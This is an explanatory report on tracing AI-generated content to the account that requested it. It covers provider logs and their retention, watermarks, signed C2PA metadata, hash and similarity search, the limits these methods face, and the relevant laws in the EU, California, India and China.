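# Tracing AI-Generated Content Back to the Account That Requested It

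## From a harmful output to a responsible person: the links in the chain

Tracing AI-generated content means trying to find out who asked an AI system to make a particular image, recording, video, text or program. Most people use these systems by opening an account on a company's website or app and typing a request (the prompt). Since every request passes through the company, it can record each one and put a mark in whatever it returns. Either may help an investigator trace the result when it turns up in a fraud or a blackmail attempt. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the documented misuses of generated content, though they add that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

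The *artifact* is the content under investigation. The *requesting account* is the account whose request produced it, and the *requester* is the person who made that request. The requester may not be the person the account is registered to.

### Four links

Suppose a photograph of a town councillor taking an envelope of cash appears on a social network, and the councillor says it is a fake. An investigator needs four steps to trace the picture to someone a court can hold responsible.

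The first link leads from the artifact to the service that made it. The picture may not visibly show which company that was, and there is no single place to ask. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide from the Brookings Institution, points out that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark. A checker therefore has to try each company's detector in turn, and negative results may only mean that the checker hasn't tried the right one.

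Next, the service has to find the requesting account among what may be millions of customers. Investigators then have to link the account to the person who made the request. People register under false names, share passwords and steal logins, and the person at the keyboard may be working for somebody else, as happened with the January 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. Last, the evidence has to be strong enough for somebody to act on. A platform can suspend an account on much less proof than a criminal court needs to convict.

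Each step can fail while the other three work perfectly, and the chances multiply. If every step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it succeeded, the chance of getting all the way through is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

or about two cases in three. The 90% is only an illustration. But the arithmetic explains why a watermark that a laboratory reads correctly 99% of the time is a poor guide to how often an investigation ends with the right name. Making one of the four links perfect lifts the total to just 73%, while a single link that works half the time drags it down to 36%.

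Even ambitious technical proposals tend to cover only part of this chain. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes what it calls an end-to-end pipeline. A classifier flags harmful combinations of picture and text in a post, a decoder extracts an encrypted identifier from the picture, and a controlled decryption step links the identifier to the originating user. That user is an entry in a customer database, and it remains open who was at the keyboard and whether a court would accept the decoding. The paper also highlights that a picture that breaks no rule by itself can become harmful once someone adds a misleading caption, so the person who requested it may not be the person who did the damage. For the same reason, the account that posted the councillor's picture is not necessarily the account that requested it.

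### Logs, metadata and watermarks

A *provider log* is the service's record of a request, including the account that made it, the time, the network address, the prompt and the output. Providers differ in how much of this they keep and for how long. The log is kept on the provider's machines, where the user can't reach it. The other two tools travel with the file, so anyone who has the file can tamper with them.

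*Signed metadata* is information attached to a file together with a cryptographic signature. The provider uses a secret key to compute the signature from the file and the metadata, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether either has changed since. However, a person can still delete the metadata along with its signature, and software often drops both by accident, as *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) notes in its account of the watermark that Google puts on its generated images.

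A *watermark* is a hidden signal in the content itself. In Google's system, an encoder program makes faint changes to the finished picture, and a decoder program looks for them later. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. An investigator who finds a *zero-bit* mark learns only that the mark is present, which indicates that the provider's system made the content. A *multi-bit* mark carries a message. *UniMark* (2026), which proposes such a scheme for images, lists user identifiers, timestamps and model versions as possible contents. Twenty-seven bits are enough to give each of 100 million accounts its own number. *T2SMark* (2025) describes a provider that assigns every account an identity watermark, reads the mark from a suspect image, and looks for the match in its account database. A provider that would rather not put a customer number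 in every picture can use a *request identifier*, a random number for one generation that is meaningless to anyone without the log.

Providers combine these tools because each has gaps. The European Commission's code of practice on marking AI content, published in June 2026, asks signatories to use at least two methods in most cases, normally signed metadata and a watermark. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) says this is because no single technique currently meets EU law's four requirements of effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. Logging is optional under the code, according to the law-firm summary *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

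### Three questions under one word

Someone who asks where the councillor's picture came from may want to know whether AI made it, which service made it, or which account asked for it. People often confuse these questions, and researchers use "attribution" for more than one of them. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026), it means identifying the model that produced an image, while in Jiang, Guo and colleagues' *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (2024), it means identifying the user who did. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for generated content, distinguishes model attribution from user attribution.

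General-purpose detectors try to determine whether AI made the picture by looking for statistical traces that generators leave behind. A positive result clears the councillor but provides no further lead. Gowal and colleagues argue that even a reliable detector would usually leave the finer details of an image's origin unknown, and they expect the problem to get harder as generated images improve.

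Identifying the source takes more work. A classifier can learn the patterns that particular generators leave in their images and pick the likeliest generator from a fixed list, which is called the closed-set problem. The open-set problem is harder because the classifier must also handle generators absent from its training data, either by flagging them as unknown or by grouping their images together. The result identifies a model but not always a service, since a dozen websites may offer the same freely available model.

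Two customers who send the same prompt to the same model get the same kind of picture, and the pixels don't identify either customer's account unless the provider arranged for this beforehand. Tracing an image to an account therefore depends on what the provider stored or embedded when it generated the image. Many marking schemes were never meant to identify accounts. The EU code has providers record that content is AI-generated, and Srinivasan notes that under the commitments American companies made to the White House in 2023, their watermarks "need not include any identifying user information".

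### Missed and false attributions

A *missed attribution* is a failure to name any account for an artifact that the service produced. A *false attribution* names an account that did not request the artifact.

Jiang and colleagues studied a scheme in which both errors are easy to locate. The service gives each user a string of bits and embeds it in everything that user generates. To trace a picture, the service decodes a string from it and compares that string with every string in its database using *bitwise accuracy*, the share of bits that match. For example, 60 matching bits out of 64 is about 94%. If the best match reaches a set threshold, the service treats the picture as its own output and names the user whose string matched best. Otherwise, it names nobody.

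They then define three rates. The true detection rate (TDR) is the chance that a user's picture reaches the threshold at all. The true attribution rate (TAR) is the chance that it reaches the threshold and the right user is the best match. The false detection rate (FDR) is the chance that content no AI made reaches the threshold anyway. The two kinds of error follow:

- missed attribution: 1 − TDR
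- a detected picture that the program fails to pin on the right user, because someone else's string matches as well or better: TDR − TAR
- a customer's name on content that no AI made: FDR

A high TAR alone does not show how the remaining cases fail. At a TAR of 98%, the other 2% could all have no match or all be matched to the wrong customer. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but leaves more generated pictures untraced. The number of customers also matters, because each additional customer's string adds another chance of an accidental match.

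A missed attribution stops the investigation, whereas a false one lets it continue, and accurate work at later steps then makes the error worse. If the service names the wrong account and the police correctly identify its owner, they have identified an innocent person. The 66% figure above covers only the successes. It doesn't show how the other 34% divides between cases that end without a suspect and cases that identify the wrong person.

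### Who stands in the way

How well any of this works depends heavily on what the other side is doing, and published results usually assume one particular opponent.

The easiest case is the careless user, who makes no attempt to hide. They may still damage the evidence by cropping a picture, adding a caption or uploading it to a site that compresses it. Gowal and colleagues tested their watermark against 30 such everyday changes, chosen partly because any smartphone or social media app can make them. Jiang and colleagues found that attribution stayed highly accurate after common processing such as JPEG compression.

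A user may also try to break the link by stripping the metadata or removing the watermark. Success against a watermark depends on the attacker's access to the watermarking system. Jiang and colleagues report that current image watermarks do not withstand an attacker who has the decoder. An attacker who can only send a limited number of test images to the provider's detector has to degrade the image considerably to remove the watermark. Gowal and colleagues regard perfect security as impossible and aim instead to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

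The most troubling opponent wants someone else to take the blame. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) considers people who make harmful content without using a provider's service, then add that provider's watermark to accuse it falsely. If the watermark carries a user number, the false accusation would name a customer. A *forged mark* is a watermark or metadata record placed on content that the named account never requested. Tests showing that a watermark resists removal are not evidence that it resists forgery. Someone who has stolen a customer's password can frame that customer without forging a mark, because the log will correctly show that the customer's account made the request.

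### Models on the user's own computer

Everything so far applies only when the request went through a company. Developers release many models as *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and run the model on their own machine. A request made this way doesn't reach a provider, so there is no provider log and no requesting account.

Marking works little better, because the user controls it. Srinivasan observes that where the watermark is a separate step in the software, disabling it can be as simple as removing a few lines of code. Developers can instead train the signal into the weights, so that ordinary use of the model produces marked output. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this for text in *OpenMarkX*, with a detector set to raise a false alarm on 5% of unmarked passages. Their method still caught 70% of the model's output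 after 300 steps of further training by a user, and 37% after 1,500 steps. The best earlier methods caught 48% and 23%. This is real progress on the technical problem, but even an indelible mark would not help much here, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same weights and so the same mark, which can identify the model but not the person running it.

Some offenders know this. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, describe open models as the tool of choice for people who generate such material (*Harm without limits*, 2026). They saw members of some dark web forums warn each other against cloud services because of surveillance, data retention and traceability, and some forums banned anyone who tried to use them. These communities are unusually cautious, and people who misuse AI on impulse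 may not behave the same way. Avoiding cloud services also seems to mean giving up less capability than it used to. The charity cites an estimate that open models trail commercial ones by several months, and a warning from experts that the gap is narrowing.

For an artifact made this way, investigators have to rely on other evidence, such as the account that posted the file or a seized computer. Whether a provider can log a request depends on where the model runs, not on who published it. When a company offers an open-weight model through its own website, requests pass through its machines, and it can log them like any other provider.

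## Provider logs and how an artifact is matched against them

A provider log helps an investigator only if the record of the request still exists and someone can find it among billions of others using only the generated picture or text.

### What one record contains

Say the investigator has worked out which image service made the councillor's picture. The provider log for that one request would typically hold:

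- the account number, which the service ties to an email address and, for paying customers, to billing details
- the time of the request, which must fall before the picture first appeared online
- the network address (IP address) of the connection that sent the request
- the prompt, along with anything the user uploaded, such as a genuine photograph of the councillor
- the output, or a pointer to the place where the service stores it
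- the model version and settings, sometimes including the seed, the random number from which generation started

The generation settings in a log may support a match even after the stored image is gone. With the seed, the prompt and the same model version, an engineer can often regenerate something very close to the original picture.

Real logs are harder to interpret than this list. The News Plaintiffs (2026), publishers suing the ChatGPT maker OpenAI over copyright, quote a letter in which the company said it did not "have documentation detailing the meaning of all the fields in conversation logs". An outsider who receives such a log needs an engineer to explain it.

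The account in the log may belong to a business. Many apps send their customers' requests to a model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. The model provider sees only the app maker's account, which may cover thousands of people. To trace the request to one customer, the investigator needs the app maker's log, if it keeps one.

### How long the record lasts

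Retention periods vary even between one company's products. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes the arrangements below. The last column shows which products fell under a 2025 court order that suspended normal deletion.

| Product | How long OpenAI keeps the content | Under the 2025 order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes |
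| ChatGPT Team | Each user decides; deleted or unsaved chats go within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide; deleted chats go within 30 days | No |
| API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs it | No |

OpenAI exempts material from deletion when it has to keep it for legal or security reasons, so a chat flagged by its abuse filters may be kept longer than an ordinary one. Under zero retention, there are no stored chats to search.

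Thirty days is short for most investigations. Suppose someone generates the councillor's picture on 1 March, deletes the chat the next day, and posts the picture in May, just before an election. OpenAI would have deleted its copy by the start of April. The police can ask a provider to freeze records, and under its government data request policy, OpenAI (2026) preserves them for up to 90 days, with one extension of another 90. But a freeze can't recover deleted records, and it is hard to request one before knowing which account is involved.

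Even chats that nobody deletes become harder to search with age, so an investigator may be unable to retrieve an old chat that the provider still stores. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps logs in searchable "30-day tables" and then either deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. They allege that it compressed tens of billions of consumer logs on at least 24 occasions after The New York Times sued, making them unsearchable. Vincent Monaco, who testified for OpenAI, declared in August 2025 that he knew of no earlier effort to pull individual conversations out of the main offline store.

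### The order that stopped deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers followed. The dispute is over the use of millions of news articles to build AI systems (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because its answers might contain copied articles, so any deleted chat could have been evidence.

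On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, and OpenAI did not tell its users about it until June 5, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. OpenAI said it was storing the data separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it.

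The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty by agreement and let OpenAI resume normal deletion from September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and to go on preserving the logs of accounts linked to several dozen websites that the publishers had listed. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 may therefore still be in the separate store, while one that the same user deleted a year later is probably gone.

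The parties dispute how fully OpenAI complied. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a district judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million logs, with identifying details removed, from the tens of billions it keeps in the ordinary course of business. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had to replace about 5% of that sample because it had kept deleting chats, and in July 2026 they asked the court to sanction it. OpenAI replied that they were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

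The dispute has also produced conflicting accounts of whether OpenAI can search its logs by content. In May 2025 Monaco swore that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific text and would have to build one. The News Plaintiffs call this false. They point out that by June 2023 OpenAI had assembled 78 million conversations with personal details removed, and that soon after the lawsuit began it searched its API logs for the examples attached to the complaint.

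Both sides could be partly right, since 78 million prepared conversations are less than 1% of tens of billions of compressed ones. For tracing, it matters more that OpenAI searched its 30-day tables when the court ordered a sampling exercise, which suggests that a provider can search recent logs when it has to. The prepared collections are less helpful because a match in a de-identified log shows that the service produced a text, but not who asked for it. Removing personal details can also hinder the search. OpenAI's first version of the 20 million logs contained 19 billion redactions, and the News Plaintiffs complain that even the later version redacts names and web domains they needed to search for.

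### Searching with only the artifact

Providers' usual procedures are designed for investigators who already have an account in mind. OpenAI requires government requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". For civil cases, OpenAI (2026) suggests providing an email address and warns that a name, network address or phone number alone may not be enough. Someone who has only the councillor's picture is instead asking the company to search everyone's records for a match.

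The strictest search uses an *exact hash*. A program such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte number, and the provider looks for that number in its log. Identical files always give the same number, and two different files have a negligible chance of doing so, so the search returns either nothing or a near-certain match to one or more stored files. Ten billion of these hashes would fill only 320 gigabytes, so a provider could keep them long after deleting the pictures.

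Exact hashing fails after almost any change to the content. A screenshot, a crop or a social network's compression produces a new file with an unrelated hash, and so does deleting the metadata, even though every pixel stays the same. For text, changing one comma is enough. Exact hashing works best when police find the original download on a seized computer, and poorly on content that has been shared online.

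A *perceptual hash* is a fingerprint of how a picture looks, designed to survive small changes. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grid nine cells wide and eight high, converts it to grey, and records for each pair of neighbours in a row whether the left cell is brighter than the right. Each of the eight rows has eight pairs, so the hash has 64 bits. Compression and resizing flip only a few of them, so the provider looks for stored hashes that differ from the suspect picture's hash in at most, say, 10 bits. Somebody then has to compare the candidates with the suspect picture by eye or with a more precise program.

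Searching a large log can produce many accidental matches. If fingerprints were random, two unrelated ones would agree to within 10 bits about once in 100 million comparisons, so a search of ten billion stored pictures would return about 100 of them. Allowing only 5 differing bits cuts the expected number to less than 0.005, but may miss a moderately edited copy. Real pictures match by accident more often than random fingerprints would, because portraits, for example, tend to resemble other portraits. Mirroring, rotating or heavily cropping the picture, or pasting it into a larger collage, defeats this simple fingerprint at any sensible threshold.

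### Similarity search

A more forgiving approach compares content. The provider runs each stored output through an encoder, a program that turns it into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that outputs with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same to the suspect artifact and computes

score = max over i of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

where y′ is the artifact's vector and yᵢ is the vector of stored output number i. The fraction is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If the best score exceeds a threshold, the provider reports a match.

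Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested this idea on text. They had three language models answer questions at length, stored the answers, and rewrote them with a paraphrasing program that changed wording and sentence order. They then searched for the originals using vectors that represent meaning and, separately, BM25, a standard word-matching method that gives rare words more weight. For each method, they set the threshold so that 1% of human-written texts would be falsely matched.

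After the heaviest rewriting, word matching still caught 96% to 98% of the answers, depending on the model, while vector matching caught 85% to 88%. For the two models that the researchers could watermark, the watermark survived in 56% and 51% of cases.

The researchers also increased the database from one million stored outputs to 15 million. Detection of paraphrased text fell from 98.3% to 97.3% on a collection based on old books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% on one based on Wikipedia. The second drop is worrying because a large provider's log holds over a thousand times as many entries as the largest database tested. One remedy the researchers suggest is to search only the period in which the text was probably generated. That works for a student's essay, where the deadline narrows the period, but a blackmailer can wait so long before using the text that the period is hard to guess.

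Storage and search time are less of an obstacle. In 2023 Krishna and colleagues estimated that a month of ChatGPT's text would take up five terabytes, about as much as a portable hard disk holds, and that searching it would take 130 seconds on a laptop-class processor. ChatGPT has grown a great deal since then, but so have the storage and computing power available to providers.

These results are also dated because anyone can now ask a chatbot for a far more thorough rewrite than the 2023 program could manage. The experiment also measured detection, which is easier than naming an account. It counted a success whenever any stored output scored above the threshold, even if the paraphrase came from a different one. Once accounts are attached to the stored outputs, each false alarm also names a customer. At a 1% false alarm rate, if the police submitted 1,000 threatening letters written by people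 without AI, about ten would be matched to a customer's account.

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, suggests that courts could use such databases when a party requests access, but notes that privacy law may limit what companies can store. European law gives people a right to have personal data deleted, which a cautious offender could use to erase the evidence. Krishna and colleagues think detection is a good enough reason to override such requests temporarily. They add that a provider could use the database to show that a malicious text did not come from its model. The database could only show this for the period it covers, and a search might miss a thoroughly rewritten text.

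The same formula works for pictures, video and sound, given a suitable encoder. In *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), OpenAI said it had internal reverse-image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora, its video generator, "with high accuracy", but it published no error rates with the claim. Tracing a video to Sora also identifies only the service that made it. In the *Sora 2* system card, OpenAI describes the aim more modestly, as helping to assess whether a video or audio clip came from its products. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026, but people will go on sharing its videos, and any future search depends on the company keeping the records of a product it no longer runs.

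Picture encoders are usually better than simple perceptual hashes at matching copies that have been cropped or had their colours changed. But if two customers ask for a picture of the same councillor taking an envelope of cash, their pictures may score as near-duplicates. The search then produces a shortlist, and somebody has to compare details such as the folds in the jacket to decide which stored picture is the source.

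### Searching by prompt

An investigator can also start from the request, by searching the logs with a phrase or a description of what the requester probably typed. The search returns a list of accounts whose prompts match. It works well when the wording is known, as in a 2025 case in Maine, where investigators used a warrant to give OpenAI the text of prompts and request the account. Lawyers call this kind of warrant a reverse prompt warrant.

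An investigator who has only the artifact has to guess how the prompt was worded. The requester may have written in another language or used a vague description to get past the filters. A long session may end with "same again but make the envelope thicker", which mentions neither the councillor nor the bribe. If the name appears only in the caption of an uploaded photograph, a search of typed text will miss it. Even a matching prompt proves little by itself, because a hundred people might type a well-known councillor's name and the word "bribe" in the week of a scandal, most of them to ask about the news.

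### Why one output matches many accounts and another only one

Short outputs are hard to trace because a model gives many people the same ones. A simple calculation shows how quickly length helps. Language models write in tokens, chunks of text that average a little less than a word. Suppose that at each token the model in effect tosses a coin between two equally likely continuations. The chance that a second run of the same prompt gives exactly the same text is then 1/2 for one token, 1/4 for two, and 2⁻ⁿ for n tokens. If a million other accounts send that prompt, the number expected to receive an identical text is

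1,000,000 × 2⁻ⁿ

For a ten-token birthday greeting, that comes to about 977 accounts. The number falls to roughly one at 20 tokens and to less than one millionth at 40, so a long text can be matched to a single account even though every customer asked for the same thing.

The coin toss is a simplification. A model that always picks the likeliest word gives everyone who enters the same prompt the same answer, however long it is. A model will also recite a famous passage, such as the Gettysburg Address, to every customer who asks for it. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data too, so that the provider can recognise recited text. Approximate search needs longer texts than the calculation implies, because it also accepts near-matches. In their test on two million stored outputs, it caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when the query was 20 tokens long. The rate levelled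 off at around 50 tokens, so a threatening text message may be too short to match.

A long, unusual text can also match the wrong account because people paste other people's writing into chatbots. A woman who receives a blackmail letter may ask ChatGPT to translate it or advise her on what to do, and her account then contains the letter or something close to it. Krishna and colleagues propose searching prompts together with outputs to catch offenders who generate a long text in small pieces, but that search would also match the woman's account. Searching outputs alone doesn't remove the problem, since a chatbot that proofreads somebody else's letter returns nearly all of it. Before treating a match as an attribution, the investigator needs to read the surrounding conversation and check whether the artifact was already in circulation.

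### Could someone have changed the log?

Matching an artifact to an account assumes that the log is accurate. An employee with access to the database, or an intruder who steals that employee's login, could change the account number on a record. Routine maintenance is more likely to damage records. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had to replace 731,402 conversations in the 20-million-conversation sample because of a processing error, which shows how records can drop out of a large system by accident.

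Access controls reduce the risk. Cryptography can do something different, which is to make later changes visible. In a *hash chain*, the service computes a hash for each new record from the record itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

If someone alters record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An insider who controls the whole log could recompute all of them, so the provider must regularly put the latest hash where the insider can't alter it, for instance by publishing it or storing it with an outside timestamping company. A digital signature on each batch shows that it was signed with the provider's key, but an insider who can use the key can also sign a false batch.

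An *append-only* log follows the same principle, in that the service may add records but never change or remove them. Many such logs arrange the hashes in a tree, which makes a single record quick to check. In a log of a billion entries, a court's expert would need only about 30 hashes, roughly one kilobyte, to confirm that a record belongs to the version the provider committed to, without seeing anybody else's chats.

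A provider that promises to delete chats within 30 days can still keep a permanent log. It usually does this by keeping only hashes in the log and storing the content separately. The provider mixes a random number into each hash, because otherwise anyone could test guesses at a short prompt until one matched. When it deletes the chat, it also deletes the random number, and the remaining hash reveals practically nothing.

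These methods protect a record only once it is in the log. If a bug attaches a request to the wrong account, or an insider writes a false record, the chain will preserve the false information. This is one reason to compare the log with outside evidence, such as a watermark in the artifact or the account's login records.

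## Signed metadata and the laws that require identifiers

Searching a log for a picture by its appearance often returns only a shortlist. If the councillor's picture still has its signed metadata, the investigator can read which service made it and when, and may also find a number that matches exactly one entry in the provider's log.

The main open standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind it. The public knows its records as Content Credentials. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the EU code's description of signed metadata, although the code doesn't name C2PA.

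### Inside a manifest

C2PA calls each record a *manifest*. According to the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, it consists of assertions, a claim and a signature, which a program called the claim generator puts together. For the councillor's picture, the image service would run this program just before delivering the file:

1. It writes *assertions*, which are short statements about the file: that an AI model created it, which tool did so, and when. It may add a thumbnail of the picture.
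2. It hashes the file, leaving out the space reserved for the manifest, and records the hash in another assertion.
3. It writes a *claim* that lists a hash of every assertion.
4. It signs the claim with the service's secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner. It can also get a time-stamp from an outside company.
5. It embeds the manifest in the file.

If a₁ is the assertion with the file's hash and a₂ to aₙ are the others, then

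a₁ = H(file without manifest)

claim = [H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)]

signature = Sign(secret key, claim)

If someone changes the creation date from March to May, the altered assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. The forger can correct that hash, but then the signature no longer matches the claim, and nobody can make a new signature that does without the service's secret key. Painting out the envelope of cash fails in the same way, except that the first mismatch is with the hash of the file.

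A verifier works through the same structure in reverse, following the order that C2PA prescribes. It finds the current manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. Next it checks the assertions and the manifests of any *ingredients*, the earlier files that went into this one. Finally it hashes the content and compares the result with the recorded hash. Certificates expire, but the time-stamp shows that the service signed while its certificate was valid, so the check still works years later.

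A successful check proves that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true. Anybody can create a key and sign a manifest that names a famous image service, so the verifier also has to decide whether to trust the signer. The specification leaves that decision to a separate trust list, according to the *C2PA overview* on imgkey, an explanatory site.

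Ingredients can give an investigator an extra lead. If the requester uploaded a genuine photograph of the councillor, the camera may have written its own manifest, and the image service may have kept it. The investigator could then learn the camera model and look for where the requester found the photograph.

### Fields that could lead to a user

*Identity Assertion* (2024), from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), explains that the signature on a manifest normally comes from the vendor of the software or hardware that created it. CAWG adds an optional field in which people can prove that they control a digital identity and describe their part in making the work. Photographers have a reason to fill it in because they want credit, but a blackmailer will leave it empty.

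Other fields can identify someone by accident. Editing software may add an author's name from its settings, and an uploaded photograph may contain a camera serial number or the coordinates where it was taken. These details can mislead, because anyone can type a false author's name, and the photographer could be a local journalist with no connection to the fake.

Most image services record the provider, the tool and the time in a file's metadata, but not the user. Anyone who receives the file can read its metadata, so a service that added an email address to every picture would expose all its customers in order to trace a few. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) encourages providers to add details such as the company's name and a timestamp, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information. If a user asks for personal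 details to be included, or they are strictly necessary, the code recommends putting them in a separate field.

### A number that names nobody

A request identifier avoids this exposure. The provider writes a random number into each picture's manifest and logs the number with the account, so an investigator who reads the number from the file can ask the provider for the matching log entry.

With 128 random bits per identifier, the chance that any two of ten billion pictures share one is less than one in a billion billion. At 16 bytes for the identifier and 8 for the account number, a table of ten billion entries takes up only 240 gigabytes, so the provider could keep it, like a list of exact hashes, after deleting the prompts and pictures. The table would still hold personal data, though, and once the provider deletes an entry, it can no longer use the table to trace that identifier to an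 account.

The number has to be new for each request. If a service gave each account one permanent random number, anyone could collect pictures with the same number and see that they came from one customer. If that customer posted just one of the pictures under their real name, anyone could then identify them as the source of all the others.

The signature also protects the identifier. Changing the identifier invalidates the signature, and if someone copies the whole manifest onto another picture, that picture's hash won't match the one in the manifest.

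### How metadata gets lost

A screenshot always loses the manifest, because the phone or computer saves what is on the screen as a new file. Text copied from a chat window has no place to store metadata.

Converting a file to another format has less predictable results. Some programs discard the metadata. Others copy it into the new file, but the file's bytes have changed, so the content hash no longer matches. The copied manifest can still help, since the signature on the claim remains valid and the investigator can read the request identifier. The hash no longer proves that the manifest belongs to this picture, but comparing the picture with the thumbnail or the provider's stored output may provide that proof. Editing software that supports C2PA can avoid the problem by writing a new manifest and keeping the old one as an ingredient.

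Social platforms usually process uploaded files, and this often removes metadata. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded one Sora video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. The test measured what viewers saw. It doesn't show how often metadata survives, because a platform could keep the metadata without showing a label, or discard it and still show one.

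Reposting makes metadata loss more likely. If each platform kept the metadata half the time, a picture that passed through three platforms would keep it only one time in eight. Investigators do better to look for the earliest copy, or one sent as a document attachment, because many messaging apps compress photographs but leave documents unchanged.

From January 1, 2027, California's Assembly Bill 2713 will prohibit platforms with more than two million monthly users from knowingly stripping digital signatures or provenance data about the generating system (text published by CalMatters, 2026). Platforms have to comply only as far as is technically feasible, and only for data that follows widely adopted standards. The law does not require them to keep personal information. The EU code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

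### Recovering a stripped record

A provider can prepare for the loss of metadata by keeping a copy of every manifest in a database and hiding a short identifier in the picture's watermark. When an investigator finds a copy without metadata, the provider decodes the identifier and uses it to look up the manifest. The provider could instead store a perceptual hash or similar fingerprint with each manifest, which avoids hiding anything in the picture but again risks accidental matches.

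imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* calls the exact hash a *hard binding*, and the watermark or fingerprint a *soft binding*. A soft binding survives moderate changes to the picture, but the link it gives is weaker. The hash in the recovered manifest won't match the altered copy, so the connection between them depends on how reliable the watermark or fingerprint is.

Misreading a long random identifier is much less dangerous than misreading a customer number. Suppose the watermark carries a 64-bit identifier and the database holds ten billion records. If damage turns the identifier into some other random value, the chance that this value belongs to a record is

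10¹⁰ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one in two billion. The investigator almost certainly finds nothing, which is a missed attribution. With 27-bit customer numbers and 100 million accounts, about three quarters of all possible numbers are in use, so a random misreading would usually name an innocent customer. The price of the longer identifier is that the watermark has to carry more than twice as many bits.

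### What the laws require

Four sets of rules now require hidden marks on generated content, but they differ in how much they help trace that content to the account that requested it.

| Rules | In force | What the hidden mark must convey | Records about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market | That AI generated or manipulated the content | None required |
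| California AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026; revised September 30, 2026 | Provider, system and version, time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content | None required |
| India's amended IT Rules | February 20, 2026 | Which service's computer resource created or modified the content | Evidence to be preserved when a service acts against a user |
| China's labelling measures | September 1, 2025 | That the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a content number | Logs for at least six months when a user gets a copy without a visible label |

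In the EU, Article 50(2) requires only that providers mark their audio, images, video and text so that the output is detectable as artificial. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the two dates in the table, the later of which has just passed. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. By November 18, 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to the European Commission (2026).

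The code does not require a request identifier, and it expressly states that its optional logging measure is not a general commitment to keep prompts. Providers that log for detection must limit the log to output data and delete it once it has served its purpose. Any link to an account would therefore have to come from records the provider keeps for its own reasons.

The code is more useful for finding the service. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, either through a common standard that directs a query to the right one or through a readable signpost in the content. An investigator would no longer need to try each signatory's detector in turn. On request, detectors must also return a signed result with the time and a hash of the submitted file, and the investigator could attach this result to a request for account records. A company that stops offering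 its detector without a replacement must hand it to the authorities, so they can still check old content.

California's Act comes closer to supporting a trace. Lawmakers passed it as Senate Bill 942 and amended it in 2025 through Assembly Bill 853. Senate Bill 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026) revised it again and took effect immediately on September 30, 2026. The bill removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so smaller services must now also comply. The Act covers images, video and audio, but it doesn't require a mark on text such as a blackmail letter.

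The Act requires a unique identifier but does not say what it must identify, and it does not require the provider to keep a log of identifiers. A provider could generate a random number for each picture, write it into the file and keep no record of it. The identifier can be used to trace a picture to an account only if the provider chooses to store the two together.

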